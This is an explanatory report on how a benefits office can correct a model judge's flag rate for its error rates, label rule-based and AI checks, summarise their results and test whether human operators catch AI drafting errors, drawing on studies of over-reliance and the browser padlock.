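The share of drafts that a judge flags is usually not the share that are wrong. If *f* is the observed flag rate, *s* the sensitivity, *p* the specificity and *w* the share of drafts that are wrong, then

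$$f = ws + (1-w)(1-p)$$

Solving for *w* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978:

$$w = \frac{f+p-1}{s+p-1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 17% of the office's drafts, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Then

$$w = \frac{0.17+0.90-1}{0.80+0.90-1} = \frac{0.07}{0.70} = 0.10$$

So 10% of the drafts are wrong. A manager who read the flag rate as an error rate would think the assistant was much worse than it is. This judge's flag rate overstates the error rate when fewer than a third of drafts are wrong and understates it when more are.

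The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it. At the same flag rate, a specificity of 0.88 instead of 0.90 would imply that 7% of drafts were wrong, and a specificity of 0.92 would imply 12.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the office estimated sensitivity from 100 wrong drafts and specificity from 100 right ones, then ran the judge on 1,000 new drafts, the 95% interval would run from about 0% to 17%.

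Lee and colleagues suggest labeling more of whichever class contributes most to the uncertainty. Here that class is the right drafts, which are so numerous that a small change in the false-alarm rate matters a lot. With 180 right and 20 wrong drafts, the interval narrows to about 3% to 18%. This split would suit a manager who wants the overall error rate, but 20 wrong drafts are too few for the operator to estimate how many errors the judge misses.

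The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports cases where this condition fails. The denominator *s* + *p* − 1 is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another.

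The office's judge has a denominator of 0.70, so a one-point error in the flag rate moves the corrected estimate by 1.4 points. With a denominator of 0.09, the same error would move it by about 11 points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. The office should therefore measure the judge's error rates again whenever it changes the model that writes the drafts, even if the judge stays the same.

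### A fact-checker that missed misleading claims

A small study shows how uneven a checker's errors can be. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about films, a dataset of 1,724 films, and a browser extension for checking the article. The extension's automatic checker used GPT-4.1 to write and run code on the data and then return a verdict, so it was partly a hybrid check. People could also chat with the model, browse the data or draw their own charts.

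The researchers planted three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the data couldn't settle. They compared the checker's verdicts with the participants' verdicts in the 79 cases that had both.

| Type of claim | Checker right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 56 of 79 (71%) | 60 of 79 (76%) |

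The checker almost never rejected a true claim, but it missed most of the misleading ones, usually by calling them verified. An operator who knew only the 71% figure would expect it to be about equally reliable on both kinds of claim.

Most of the mistakes came from one claim. Dramas had the highest average rating in the data, but the article inferred that audiences universally prefer serious stories. The student's letter also draws a conclusion that its evidence doesn't fully support. Code can confirm an average, and a text match can confirm that the rule mentions eligible students, but neither check can show whether the conclusion follows.

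The 79 verdicts concern only six claims, so they aren't 79 independent tests, and the rates could be quite different with another article. GPT-4.1 is also an older model. The participants had often seen the checker's verdict before giving their own, so their results don't show how well people would do alone.

### Inspecting a judge's verdicts piece by piece

A language model judge usually returns one score and a paragraph of reasons for a whole answer. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also called Evalet, that rates parts of a text separately. A language model picks out the fragments that matter for a criterion, describes what each one does, and rates each as good or bad with a short reason. The system also groups similar fragments from different texts so that a reviewer can see whether the judge rates them consistently.

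Ten people who had worked with language models used both the fragment view and a version with overall scores and reasons. They reviewed a judge's verdicts on AI-written horror stories and advertisements, and listed any they disagreed with or found inconsistent. Using the fragment view, they found an average of 3.4 problems, 48% more than the 2.3 they found using overall scores. They reported about the same workload with both.

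When participants saw only overall scores, some accepted 100% if the summary seemed sensible, while others ignored the judge and read everything themselves. When the judge assessed individual fragments, participants could decide which of its verdicts to trust. In the benefits office, a verdict on the phrase "you can get benefits" with the reason "the rule requires 20 hours of work, and the letter gives none" would take seconds to check. With a score of 3 out of 5 for the whole letter, the operator would still have to find the problem.

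The fragment view has drawbacks. Participants said they lost sight of the text's overall structure and coherence, and some found the number of fragments overwhelming. They found slightly fewer problems in the stories and advertisements themselves (2.7 against 3.6), though this difference could be due to chance. The extra problems they found in the verdicts were partly matters of taste, since there was no answer key for what makes a horror story frightening. Participants were also asked to look for bad verdicts, which an operator with forty letters in the queue may not do.

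### What an operator needs beside a verdict

For the student's letter, a useful verdict might read: "Eligible only if she works 20 or more hours a week. The letter doesn't give her hours." The operator needs to see the exact claim the judge assessed and the passage it read beside the verdict, so she can check the reasoning herself. She also needs to know if repeated runs disagreed, because disagreement is a reason to read the passage even when the final verdict is a pass.

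She needs the judge's measured error rates for this kind of claim, for example, "In September's sample, this judge passed 12 of 60 unsupported student claims." A single accuracy figure would not show these rates. The office should give the date and the number of claims with the rates, and replace the rates when it changes the judge, the rubric, the threshold or the model that writes the drafts.

Some judges also state how confident they are. A judge produces a figure such as "95% confident" in the same way as its verdict, so if it has overlooked the words "only if", that oversight may make it both wrong and confident. Agreement between several confident judges doesn't solve this, since language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

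The office can test the judge's stated confidence the same way it tests the verdicts. If experts confirm only 170 of 200 verdicts marked "95% confident", the judge is right about 85% of the time on those claims when it states that confidence. Published research doesn't yet provide a general way to convert stated confidence into accuracy. Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study because most providers don't reveal the word probabilities that their measures require, and Kohli cites a 2025 finding by Jiang and colleagues that judges are poorly calibrated on items where people disagree. If the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong, the office can use its confidence to decide which letters the operator reads first, even if the percentages are too high.

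## Showing which checks are rules and which are judgments

From the 1990s on, web browsers showed a padlock beside a site's address if the connection used HTTPS, which encrypts traffic so that outsiders can't read or alter it. This deterministic check didn't cover whether the site was honest, but many users thought it did, and in 2023 Google dropped the padlock from Chrome's address bar. An operator can likewise read too much into a green tick beside a benefits letter.

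### What people thought the padlock meant

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, showed 1,880 US Chrome users a mock online shop and later asked them to pick the padlock's meanings from a list. The correct meaning, that the connection is secure, got 70%. But 74% picked "the website is secure", and 51% thought the padlock meant that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% picked the connection and nothing else. Another 59% picked it along with other promises, and 30% missed it altogether. Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reports that only 5% of UK adults understood the padlock's significance.

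A list makes it easy for people to agree with too many items, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. Felt, Reeder and colleagues, in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), asked 733 volunteers to describe the padlock in their own words, and only about 3% wrote that it meant the site was trustworthy. However, these volunteers were unusually interested in technology, and over a third of the answers mentioned security without making clear whether they meant the connection or the site.

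Misunderstanding the padlock icon seems to have affected how people judged the shop. Among people who mentioned the padlock when assessing the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

By then the padlock also carried very little information. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that over 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. Slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks, which trick people into giving up passwords, used the certificates HTTPS requires in early 2021. The two figures count different things in different years, but together they suggest that seeing a padlock lowered the odds that a page was phishing by a factor of only about 1.15. For comparison, a pass from the example check at the start lowered the odds of an error by a factor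 of 4.5.

Chrome replaced the padlock with a settings icon and kept the lock in the menu behind it. It still marks unencrypted pages as not secure. Flagging only the exceptions makes sense when nearly everything passes. The benefits office could do the same with its link check, since almost every draft will have a working link. It couldn't do this with a check that many drafts fail, because then the operator needs to know that the check ran and what it found.

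Removing a familiar mark can also make people less willing to proceed. In the survey, 74% of people who saw the padlock would probably have continued with their order, compared with 53% who saw a settings icon and 50% who saw no icon. Among those who noticed that the settings icon had replaced the padlock, only 21% would have continued, but this rose to 78% after they saw the panel describing the connection.

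Many people would not have found that panel by themselves. When asked where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, 50% chose the padlock and 40% chose the settings icon. Chromium Blog reports that people in a live experiment opened the panel more often with the new icon. A live experiment is better evidence of behavior than clicks on a mock page, but the post gives no figures. The safe assumption for the benefits office is that many operators will never open a second screen, so the first screen should show anything they need to interpret a tick.

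### Four facts for each check

A bare green tick gives only a result. The operator also needs to know what the check tested, how it worked and how far she can rely on it. A complete label has four parts:

- The proposition is the exact statement that the check tested, such as "the quoted words appear in the income manual".
- The method is a rule, a model, a hybrid of the two, or a person.
- The result is passed, failed, unresolved or not run.
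- The last part is the check's known error rate or its coverage, meaning the share of cases it can handle.

"Hybrid" checks need their own label because a fixed rule can be applied correctly to something a model misread. A person's approval also needs a label showing what the person did. Otherwise, "A supervisor compared the amount with the rate table" and "A supervisor opened the letter" might both appear as "Approved", though the first is much stronger evidence.

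"Unresolved" means the check ran but couldn't decide, for example because two runs of a model judge disagreed. "Not run" means no check took place, perhaps because the office has none for this kind of letter. The operator may be able to settle an unresolved check by supplying a missing fact, but she has to do all the work of a check that never ran. A model judge must also return "unresolved" when it can't decide, which Thinh and colleagues' checker failed to do for every unverifiable claim.

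The last part of the label depends on the method. For a rule, it should usually state coverage, as in "28 of the 400 documents have no recorded dates", because rules are seldom misapplied. For a model judge, it should give the error rates that the office has measured on its own claims, or "error rate unknown" if nobody has measured them.

The method shown has to be the one that ran on this particular draft. Regtrace's *Deterministic vs LLM-Judged Metrics*, the documentation for a tool that tests language-model output, describes a "factuality" score that normally comes from a language model. If no model is available, the software usually scores the answer by how many word sequences it shares with an expected answer, but still calls the score "factuality". It flags the result as low confidence, but the operator also needs to know that a different kind of check ran.

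### Words, shapes, colors and position

Icons that differ only in color, such as a green tick for rules and a blue one for models, may be hard for color-blind operators to tell apart. Felt and colleagues report that 8% of men are color-blind, so an office with 20 male operators has about an 81% chance of employing at least one color-blind man. They therefore required that an icon's shape alone convey the level of risk. They also criticized browsers for using similar shapes with different meanings. Chrome, for example, used a green lock for a secure connection and a red lock with a slash for a serious fault. The two locks were hard to tell apart at small sizes, and color-blind people often confuse red and green.

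Shape works well for showing whether a check passed or failed. Felt and colleagues asked 1,000 people about eight shapes in five colors, and they readily separated shapes that suggest safety, such as a lock or shield, from shapes that suggest danger, such as a triangle. Neither group had a clear favorite, but a panel only needs passes and failures to look different.

There is no equally familiar shape for a method. A robot or a sparkle might suggest AI, but it wouldn't show whether AI wrote the sentence or checked it, so the method needs a word. Novices also tend to learn software much better from text labels, with or without icons, than from icons alone.

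The wording of a label also matters. In another survey, Felt and colleagues showed 6,462 people an icon with a short phrase. With the same black circle, 40% felt "not at all safe" when the phrase was "http", compared with 58% when it was "not secure". The plain words had more effect than the technical term, so "Rule" and "AI judgment" are probably better labels than "deterministic" and "LLM-judged".

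An office could reinforce the labels by putting all the rule checks in one box and all the AI judgments in another. But a rule check and an AI judgment on the same sentence would then be in different boxes, and the operator works through a letter sentence by sentence. For a short letter, a single list seems better, with the method in a fixed column and failures at the top. This is a design judgment, because the browser studies tested single icons, not panels. As with C2PA's levels of detail for signed records, hashes and rubrics can wait for a second screen, but the method should be on the first.

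### A complete panel for one letter

Suppose an invented benefits office pays each household a maximum amount minus 30% of its counted income. On October 1, a new rate table raised the maximum for a household of three from $740 to $760 a month. On October 3, a claimant asks how much her household of three will get this month. The assistant drafts: "The most a household of three can get is $740 a month. With $900 of counted income, you will get $470." She should get $490, because the draft quotes last year's table.

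| What the check tested | Method | Result | Error rate or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate table was in force on October 3 | Rule | Failed: expired September 30 | 28 of 400 documents have no dates |
| $470 is the right amount | Hybrid | Not run: needs a current rate table | Misread income in 3 of 100 test letters |
| The rate table supports the $740 maximum | AI judgment | Passed | In September, passed 9 of 50 unsupported rate claims |
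| The quoted words appear in the rate table | Rule | Passed | Doesn't test their meaning |
| The link opens the rate table | Rule | Passed | Doesn't test the content |

All three passes are accurate. The link works, the table contains the quoted words, and it supports a maximum of $740. But all three concern the same expired table, so they can't make up for the failed date check. An operator may still find three passes together reassuring. In Thinh and colleagues' study, 12 of the 22 participants said they trusted the tools more when the results agreed and less when they were inconsistent.

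The amount check is a hybrid because a model reads the claimant's income from her letter and a fixed formula then calculates the benefit. It didn't run because it needs a table that is in force. The operator knows from the first two rows to open the new table, correct both figures and run the checks again.

### How a total hides the decisive failure

Suppose the office had let the amount check use whichever table the draft cited. It would have calculated

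$$740 - 0.30 \times 900 = 470$$

and passed. The screen could then show "4 of 5 checks passed", which sounds like a good letter with a small blemish. The claimant would get a letter that understates her benefit by $20.

An average is no better. If each rule or hybrid pass counts as 1, the failure as 0 and the judge's pass as 0.9, its stated confidence, the letter scores 3.9 / 5 = 0.78. With a threshold of 0.75, it would get a green tick. If the office then added five format checks that nearly every draft passes, such as whether the letter has a date and a case number, the score would rise to 8.9 / 10 = 0.89 with no improvement in the letter.

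Both summaries make the checks interchangeable, so a working link can make up for an expired table. An average doesn't help an operator decide whether to send a particular letter, though it might help a manager compare this month's drafts with last month's.

### A rule for the summary line

A safer summary uses the worst result among the checks that the office requires for this kind of letter:

- Rejected: at least one required check failed.
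- Unresolved: no required check failed, but at least one couldn't decide or didn't run.
- Verified: every required check passed.

The summary should also name the check that decided the result. "Rejected: rate table expired September 30" takes less than two seconds to read and shows the operator where to start. A rejected draft may still give the right answer, for example if the new table left the maximum at $740. "Required checks passed, one by AI judgment" is better than "Verified", which could suggest that someone has confirmed the answer.

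The operator has a queue, so she needs to read each result quickly. The panel above has almost 90 words and takes about 22 seconds to read, or nearly 15 minutes for 40 letters. The summary line takes about a minute for all 40. The screen could therefore show only the summary line when every required check passed and open the panel automatically in the other two cases. But she may then stop reading letters whose required checks passed, and some of those letters will be wrong.

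The worst-result rule also produces more false alarms as the office adds checks, for the same reason that two judges stop more correct drafts than one. The office should therefore require only the checks whose failure would make a letter unsafe to send, and choose them before it sees the results. For an amount, these might be the date, support and amount checks. The others can stay in the panel for information.

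There is some evidence that visible conflict helps people catch errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested answers whose explanations sometimes contained contradictory statements. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, these inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers. A list of check results with three passes and a failure keeps that kind of clue, which an average would remove.

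### Source text or a model's explanation

The most relevant experiment on what to show beside an answer comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 US adults check AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, on points such as the study's location and main finding. The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones too. On average, 30% of the answers each participant saw were wrong.

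There were three groups of 54 participants. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a fixed formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query and gives rarer words more weight. The third group saw a language model's explanation and couldn't open the article.

| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
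|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Trust in the answering AI (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The percentages of wrong answers caught and right answers accepted can be calculated from the other percentages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues found that the explanation group was significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either other group. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, because the explanation group made up for many of its missed errors by accepting nearly all the right answers.

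Overall accuracy would be even more misleading in an office with fewer errors. If only 100 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy (about 92%, compared with 89% for the whole-article group and 84% for the passages group). But it would also let through about 60 of the wrong drafts, compared with 26 for the whole-article group and 19 for the passages group.

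For short facts such as a location, accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the explanation were less accurate than people with the whole article. People who saw the passages also rejected about 16% of right answers. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to show whether it was right.

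The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the prompt for the explanations told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those replies. A judge with a strict rubric might have done much better. The experiment is still a good warning about labels, because participants were often reading an argument for the answer when they thought it was the result of a check.

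Asking people how much they trusted the explanation would not have revealed the problem. They rated it 5.7 on a seven-point scale, the same as the other group rated the whole article, but they trusted the AI that produced the answers more. The study left out articles where people had hardly opened the supporting material, so it measures how well people judge when they look at that material. The participants were members of the public, and benefits operators might be harder to persuade.

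The passages and the explanation differed in two ways, so this result doesn't show that rules work better than models. A fixed formula chose the passages and gave no verdict on the answers, while the explanation came from a model and recommended a decision. Irons and colleagues think the recommendation made the difference, since earlier research on automation suggests that people lose track of a task more easily when a machine decides for them than when it only gathers information.

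### Arguments on both sides

A model can also argue against the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested this with 125 high-school graduates, who judged AI answers to exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers chose problems that participants were unlikely to solve. With the answer alone, people accepted about 53% of wrong answers and 61% of right ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these rates to about 58% and 75%. With arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 47% of wrong answers and 68% of right ones.

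This is the pattern an office would want, but each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. Arguments on both sides can also discourage checking, as Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of reasoning steps did. People who saw it reported relying on the AI for 74% of questions, compared with 68% for people who saw no uncertainty information.

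The two studies may not conflict, because only Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could look up an answer. Arguments on both sides might help someone who can't check an answer but distract someone who can. The benefits operator can check, so a short objection with a link to the passage is probably better for her than a balanced essay.

### Mistaking a pass for the truth and a verdict for a measurement

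No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of the method label itself. Such a test would show everyone the same tick with the same error rate, but tell some people it came from a fixed rule and others it came from a language model. Without one, an office can't tell whether the label "AI judgment" makes operators more careful, or whether "Rule" makes them less careful.

The padlock is the best evidence that people can take a rule's pass to mean much more than it does. A number can make this worse. Regtrace reports a confidence of 1.0 for every deterministic check, which is reasonable in the sense that the same input always gives the same score. But an operator who sees "Quotation match: confidence 1.0" beside the $740 letter may feel certain about the amount. A rule's result should therefore appear with a sentence about what the rule tested, and without a percentage.

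Operators may make the opposite mistake with a model's verdict, treating an opinion as a measurement. Regtrace reports the judge's estimate of its own confidence on the same 0-to-1 scale it uses for rules, so a support score of 0.87 looks only slightly less certain than a rule's 1.0. Unlike the rule's score, which describes a calculation anyone can repeat, the 0.87 is a model's opinion of its own verdict. A label such as "AI judgment: the table supports $740. In September, this judge passed 9 of 50 unsupported rate claims" is longer, but the operator can see from it that a pass may be wrong.

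## Testing whether operators rely on the signals correctly

Asking operators whether they trust a redesigned panel won't show whether fewer wrong letters go out. PaperTrail's users, for example, trusted the model less but kept about as much of its draft. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that trust ratings capture a general impression of a system, while appropriate reliance depends on telling right advice from wrong in each case.

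Counting how often operators agree with the AI isn't enough either, because an operator who approves everything will look good whenever most drafts are right.

### What to measure

Four measures can come from the review screen's own log, provided experts have graded the drafts:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrong drafts accepted | Share of wrong drafts that go out with the error still in them |
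| Right drafts rejected | Share of right drafts that the operator rejects or makes wrong |
| Time per decision | Median time from opening a draft to approving or rejecting it |
| Sources opened | Share of drafts where the operator opens a cited page before deciding |

The effect of a signal is the difference it makes to each of these compared with a screen that lacks it.

Tests that use letters need to define acceptance carefully. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that studies of over-reliance have mostly used multiple-choice questions, where a person either accepts the AI's answer or doesn't. For letters, the office should measure acceptance by whether the wrong detail remains, not by how much of the text changed.

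The log of opened sources helps explain why operators approve wrong drafts. If they rarely open the page behind a wrong draft, the signal isn't prompting them to check. If they open it and approve the draft anyway, the link may lead to the wrong place or the passage may be hard to interpret. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that such traces show checking more directly than final decisions or self-reports do, though an open page doesn't prove that anyone read it.

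### Planting known errors

The office can't wait for errors to turn up by themselves, because it won't know about the ones that everybody missed. It can plant some:

1. Experts take real drafts that they have confirmed are right and put one error into each, copying mistakes the assistant has made before, such as an expired rate or a missing condition.
2. The software runs the usual checks on these drafts. The experts then add cases where the signal is wrong, with a tick on a wrong draft or a flag on a right one.
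3. Each operator uses the old panel for some weeks and the new one for others, in an order chosen at random.
4. The software mixes the planted drafts into the normal queue, at a rate of perhaps one in 20.
5. If an operator approves a planted error, the software holds the letter so that no claimant receives it.
6. Experts grade a random sample of the ordinary drafts too, which gives the rate at which operators reject right ones.

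Operators should know that the office runs such tests, but not which drafts are part of them. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, operators will probably protect themselves by rejecting more drafts that are correct.

The cases with a wrong signal are essential, because a panel can look excellent as long as its checks are right. Each combination answers a different question:

| | The check passes the draft | The check flags the draft |
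|---|---|---|
| The draft is wrong | Does a false tick stop her from looking? | Does the flag lead her to the error? |
| The draft is right | Does the tick save her time? | Does she reject it, or see that the flag is mistaken? |

The office should also report the results separately for rules, hybrid checks and AI judgments. If operators accept 35% of wrong drafts ticked by a rule and 20% of those ticked by an AI judge, they may think the rule checks more than it does, as people did with the browser padlock. The office can use the planted drafts to test the method label too.

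*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a precedent from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

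According to the review, these figures should not be applied to practice, because the system was simulated and the error rate was part of the design. The benefits office has a similar problem if it plants too many errors, because operators who keep finding them will become more alert than usual and the test will make the panel look more effective than it is.

### How many planted errors are enough

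Suppose operators accept 12 of 50 planted errors, or 24%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a share *p* measured on *n* cases, is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.24 and *n* = 50, this gives 0.259 ± 0.116, or about 14% to 37%. The office therefore can't tell whether its operators miss one error in seven or more than one in three.

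Comparing two panels takes far more cases. If the old panel's true rate is 24% and the new one's is 15%, the number of planted errors needed for each panel is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.24 \times 0.76 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.24-0.15)^2} \approx 300$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 50 errors per panel, that chance is about 20%, so a "no significant difference" result would be weak evidence that the panels perform equally well. Fifty errors per panel would be about enough if the new panel cut the rate from 24% to 5%.

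If one draft in 20 contained a planted error, ten operators who each reviewed 40 drafts a day would see a combined 20 planted errors daily. Reaching the 600 errors needed across both panels would take 30 working days. Detecting the same difference separately for rules, hybrid checks and AI judgments would take 90 working days.

The formula also treats every decision as independent, although careless operators will miss more errors than careful ones. Suppose each operator used only one panel and judged 15 planted errors, with a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person. The office would need 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4 times as many errors, or 720 per panel, and 48 operators per panel to judge them. Having every operator use both panels avoids most of this increase, because each person's results on one panel are then compared with their own results on the other.

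The new panel may not be worthwhile even if it lowers the rate of accepted errors. Suppose the panel also raises the share of correct drafts that operators reject from 5% to 12% and adds 15 seconds to each decision. In 1,000 drafts of which 100 are wrong, the office would stop 9 more errors, reject 63 more correct drafts and spend about four more hours. This might still be a good trade for letters that could cause someone to lose her benefits, but the manager should see all these figures before deciding.

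### Three ways to make people look

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), presented at the CHI 2025 conference on human-computer interaction, tested three interventions with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance exam, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers arranged for half the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

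One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a standing disclaimer to verify the information. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The ratio is the share who followed right advice divided by the share who followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 would mean they couldn't tell right advice from wrong.

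| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Standing disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implied answers made people significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. They also made people follow right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. With the jars, none of the three significantly improved it. The implied answer made people more likely to entirely ignore both bad estimates (43%, up from 15%) and good ones (33%, up from 9%).

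People spent about as long on the advice with the disclaimer as without it. They spent significantly longer with highlighting. With the jars, the implied answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer.

The disclaimer's success is weaker evidence than it looks. It improved the ratio, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.04) and was one of 36 comparisons in the table. People also saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore such a message over time, and an operator would see it 40 times a day.

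None of the interventions significantly changed final accuracy. On the logic questions, people got 36% right alone and 46% with advice, but they would have got about 50% right by always following the advice. Their confidence also rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly, which is another reason not to rely on self-reports.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

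In Bo and colleagues' study, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice. This is itself an intervention that researchers call a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause to name an alternative diagnosis.

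*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, withholding information or requiring people to make a first judgment has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

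The forcing interventions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, and too much disruption can lower performance. If the benefits operator spent a minute writing down her own answer before each of 40 drafts, it would take her 40 minutes a day. Doing this only for the eight letters that state a deadline or an amount would take eight minutes. She could look up the deadline and type it in before checking whether the draft agrees.

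Making answers easier to check may work better than making them harder to approve. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the circular at the line with the deadline would make checking that easy.

The conditions in this research differ from those in the office. Of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies, 20 used decisions with several steps and 20 used novices, whereas the benefits operator is trained and, on most screens, sees the draft straight away. Even in those studies, the interventions had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect.

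### A compulsory step that people can click through

Many systems try to guarantee a check by making a person confirm each step. For example, in CoSLR, a tool for systematic literature reviews, language models draft the research questions, search terms and report, and a researcher has to approve the results at set checkpoints before the work continues.

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, try CoSLR for about 15 minutes, then asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. On a five-point scale, 22 (35%) answered 4 or 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Because the sample is small, the share who would trust the output without that check could be anywhere from about 24% to 47%.

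This is a questionnaire about trust, and it has the weakness described above. Nobody observed whether the 22 would have approved a wrong summary, and some of the other 41 might have approved one too. It does show that we can't assume a compulsory step makes people check, since they can complete it with one click.

Islam and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, requiring more effort from users at riskier stages. A light confirmation would do for most stages, while the riskiest would require the user to open a cited source or check particular claims against it. In the benefits office, the approve button could stay off for a letter with a deadline until the operator had opened the circular. Operators might learn to open the page and close it without reading it, so the office would need to plant errors to find out whether the rule helps.

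### How a good signal wears out

A panel that passes its test can fail months later even if its design hasn't changed. One cause is habituation, in which people stop noticing something they see constantly. Another is a growing number of flags. If each of six required checks wrongly flags 5% of correct drafts, independently of the others, about 26% of correct drafts get at least one flag. An operator who reviews 36 correct drafts a day would see false flags on nine or ten of them.

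A new model can also make an operator's experience out of date. Suppose the old model often got deadlines wrong, so she learned to check them. The new one gets deadlines right but miscounts the people in a household. The assistant may be better overall, but she is still looking for errors in the wrong place. Islam and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that updating to a more accurate AI system doesn't automatically improve a team's results if the new version conflicts with what users have learned to expect.

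A label can also stay on the screen after the check behind it has become superficial. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes how this could happen to a label that worked well. Half of a first-year economics course at a British university received AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything against the course documents, and the materials carried her name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

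Exam marks for that half of the course were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than expected from the trend in the other half, mostly because marks in the other half had fallen. The results don't separate the effect of the label from that of the extra material. Interviews with 36 students are more informative about the label. Several said it was a reason to use material they would otherwise have doubted, because they trusted a person they knew. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA."

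Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label didn't end students' scrutiny, and one student said it made him more critical. But another stopped waiting for mistakes and relaxed, and a third was glad to concentrate on understanding instead of fact-checking. The last two had good reason to relax, because someone competent had checked the material. If she had missed an error, they would probably have learned it as fact. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the study doesn't show how many students would have noticed one.

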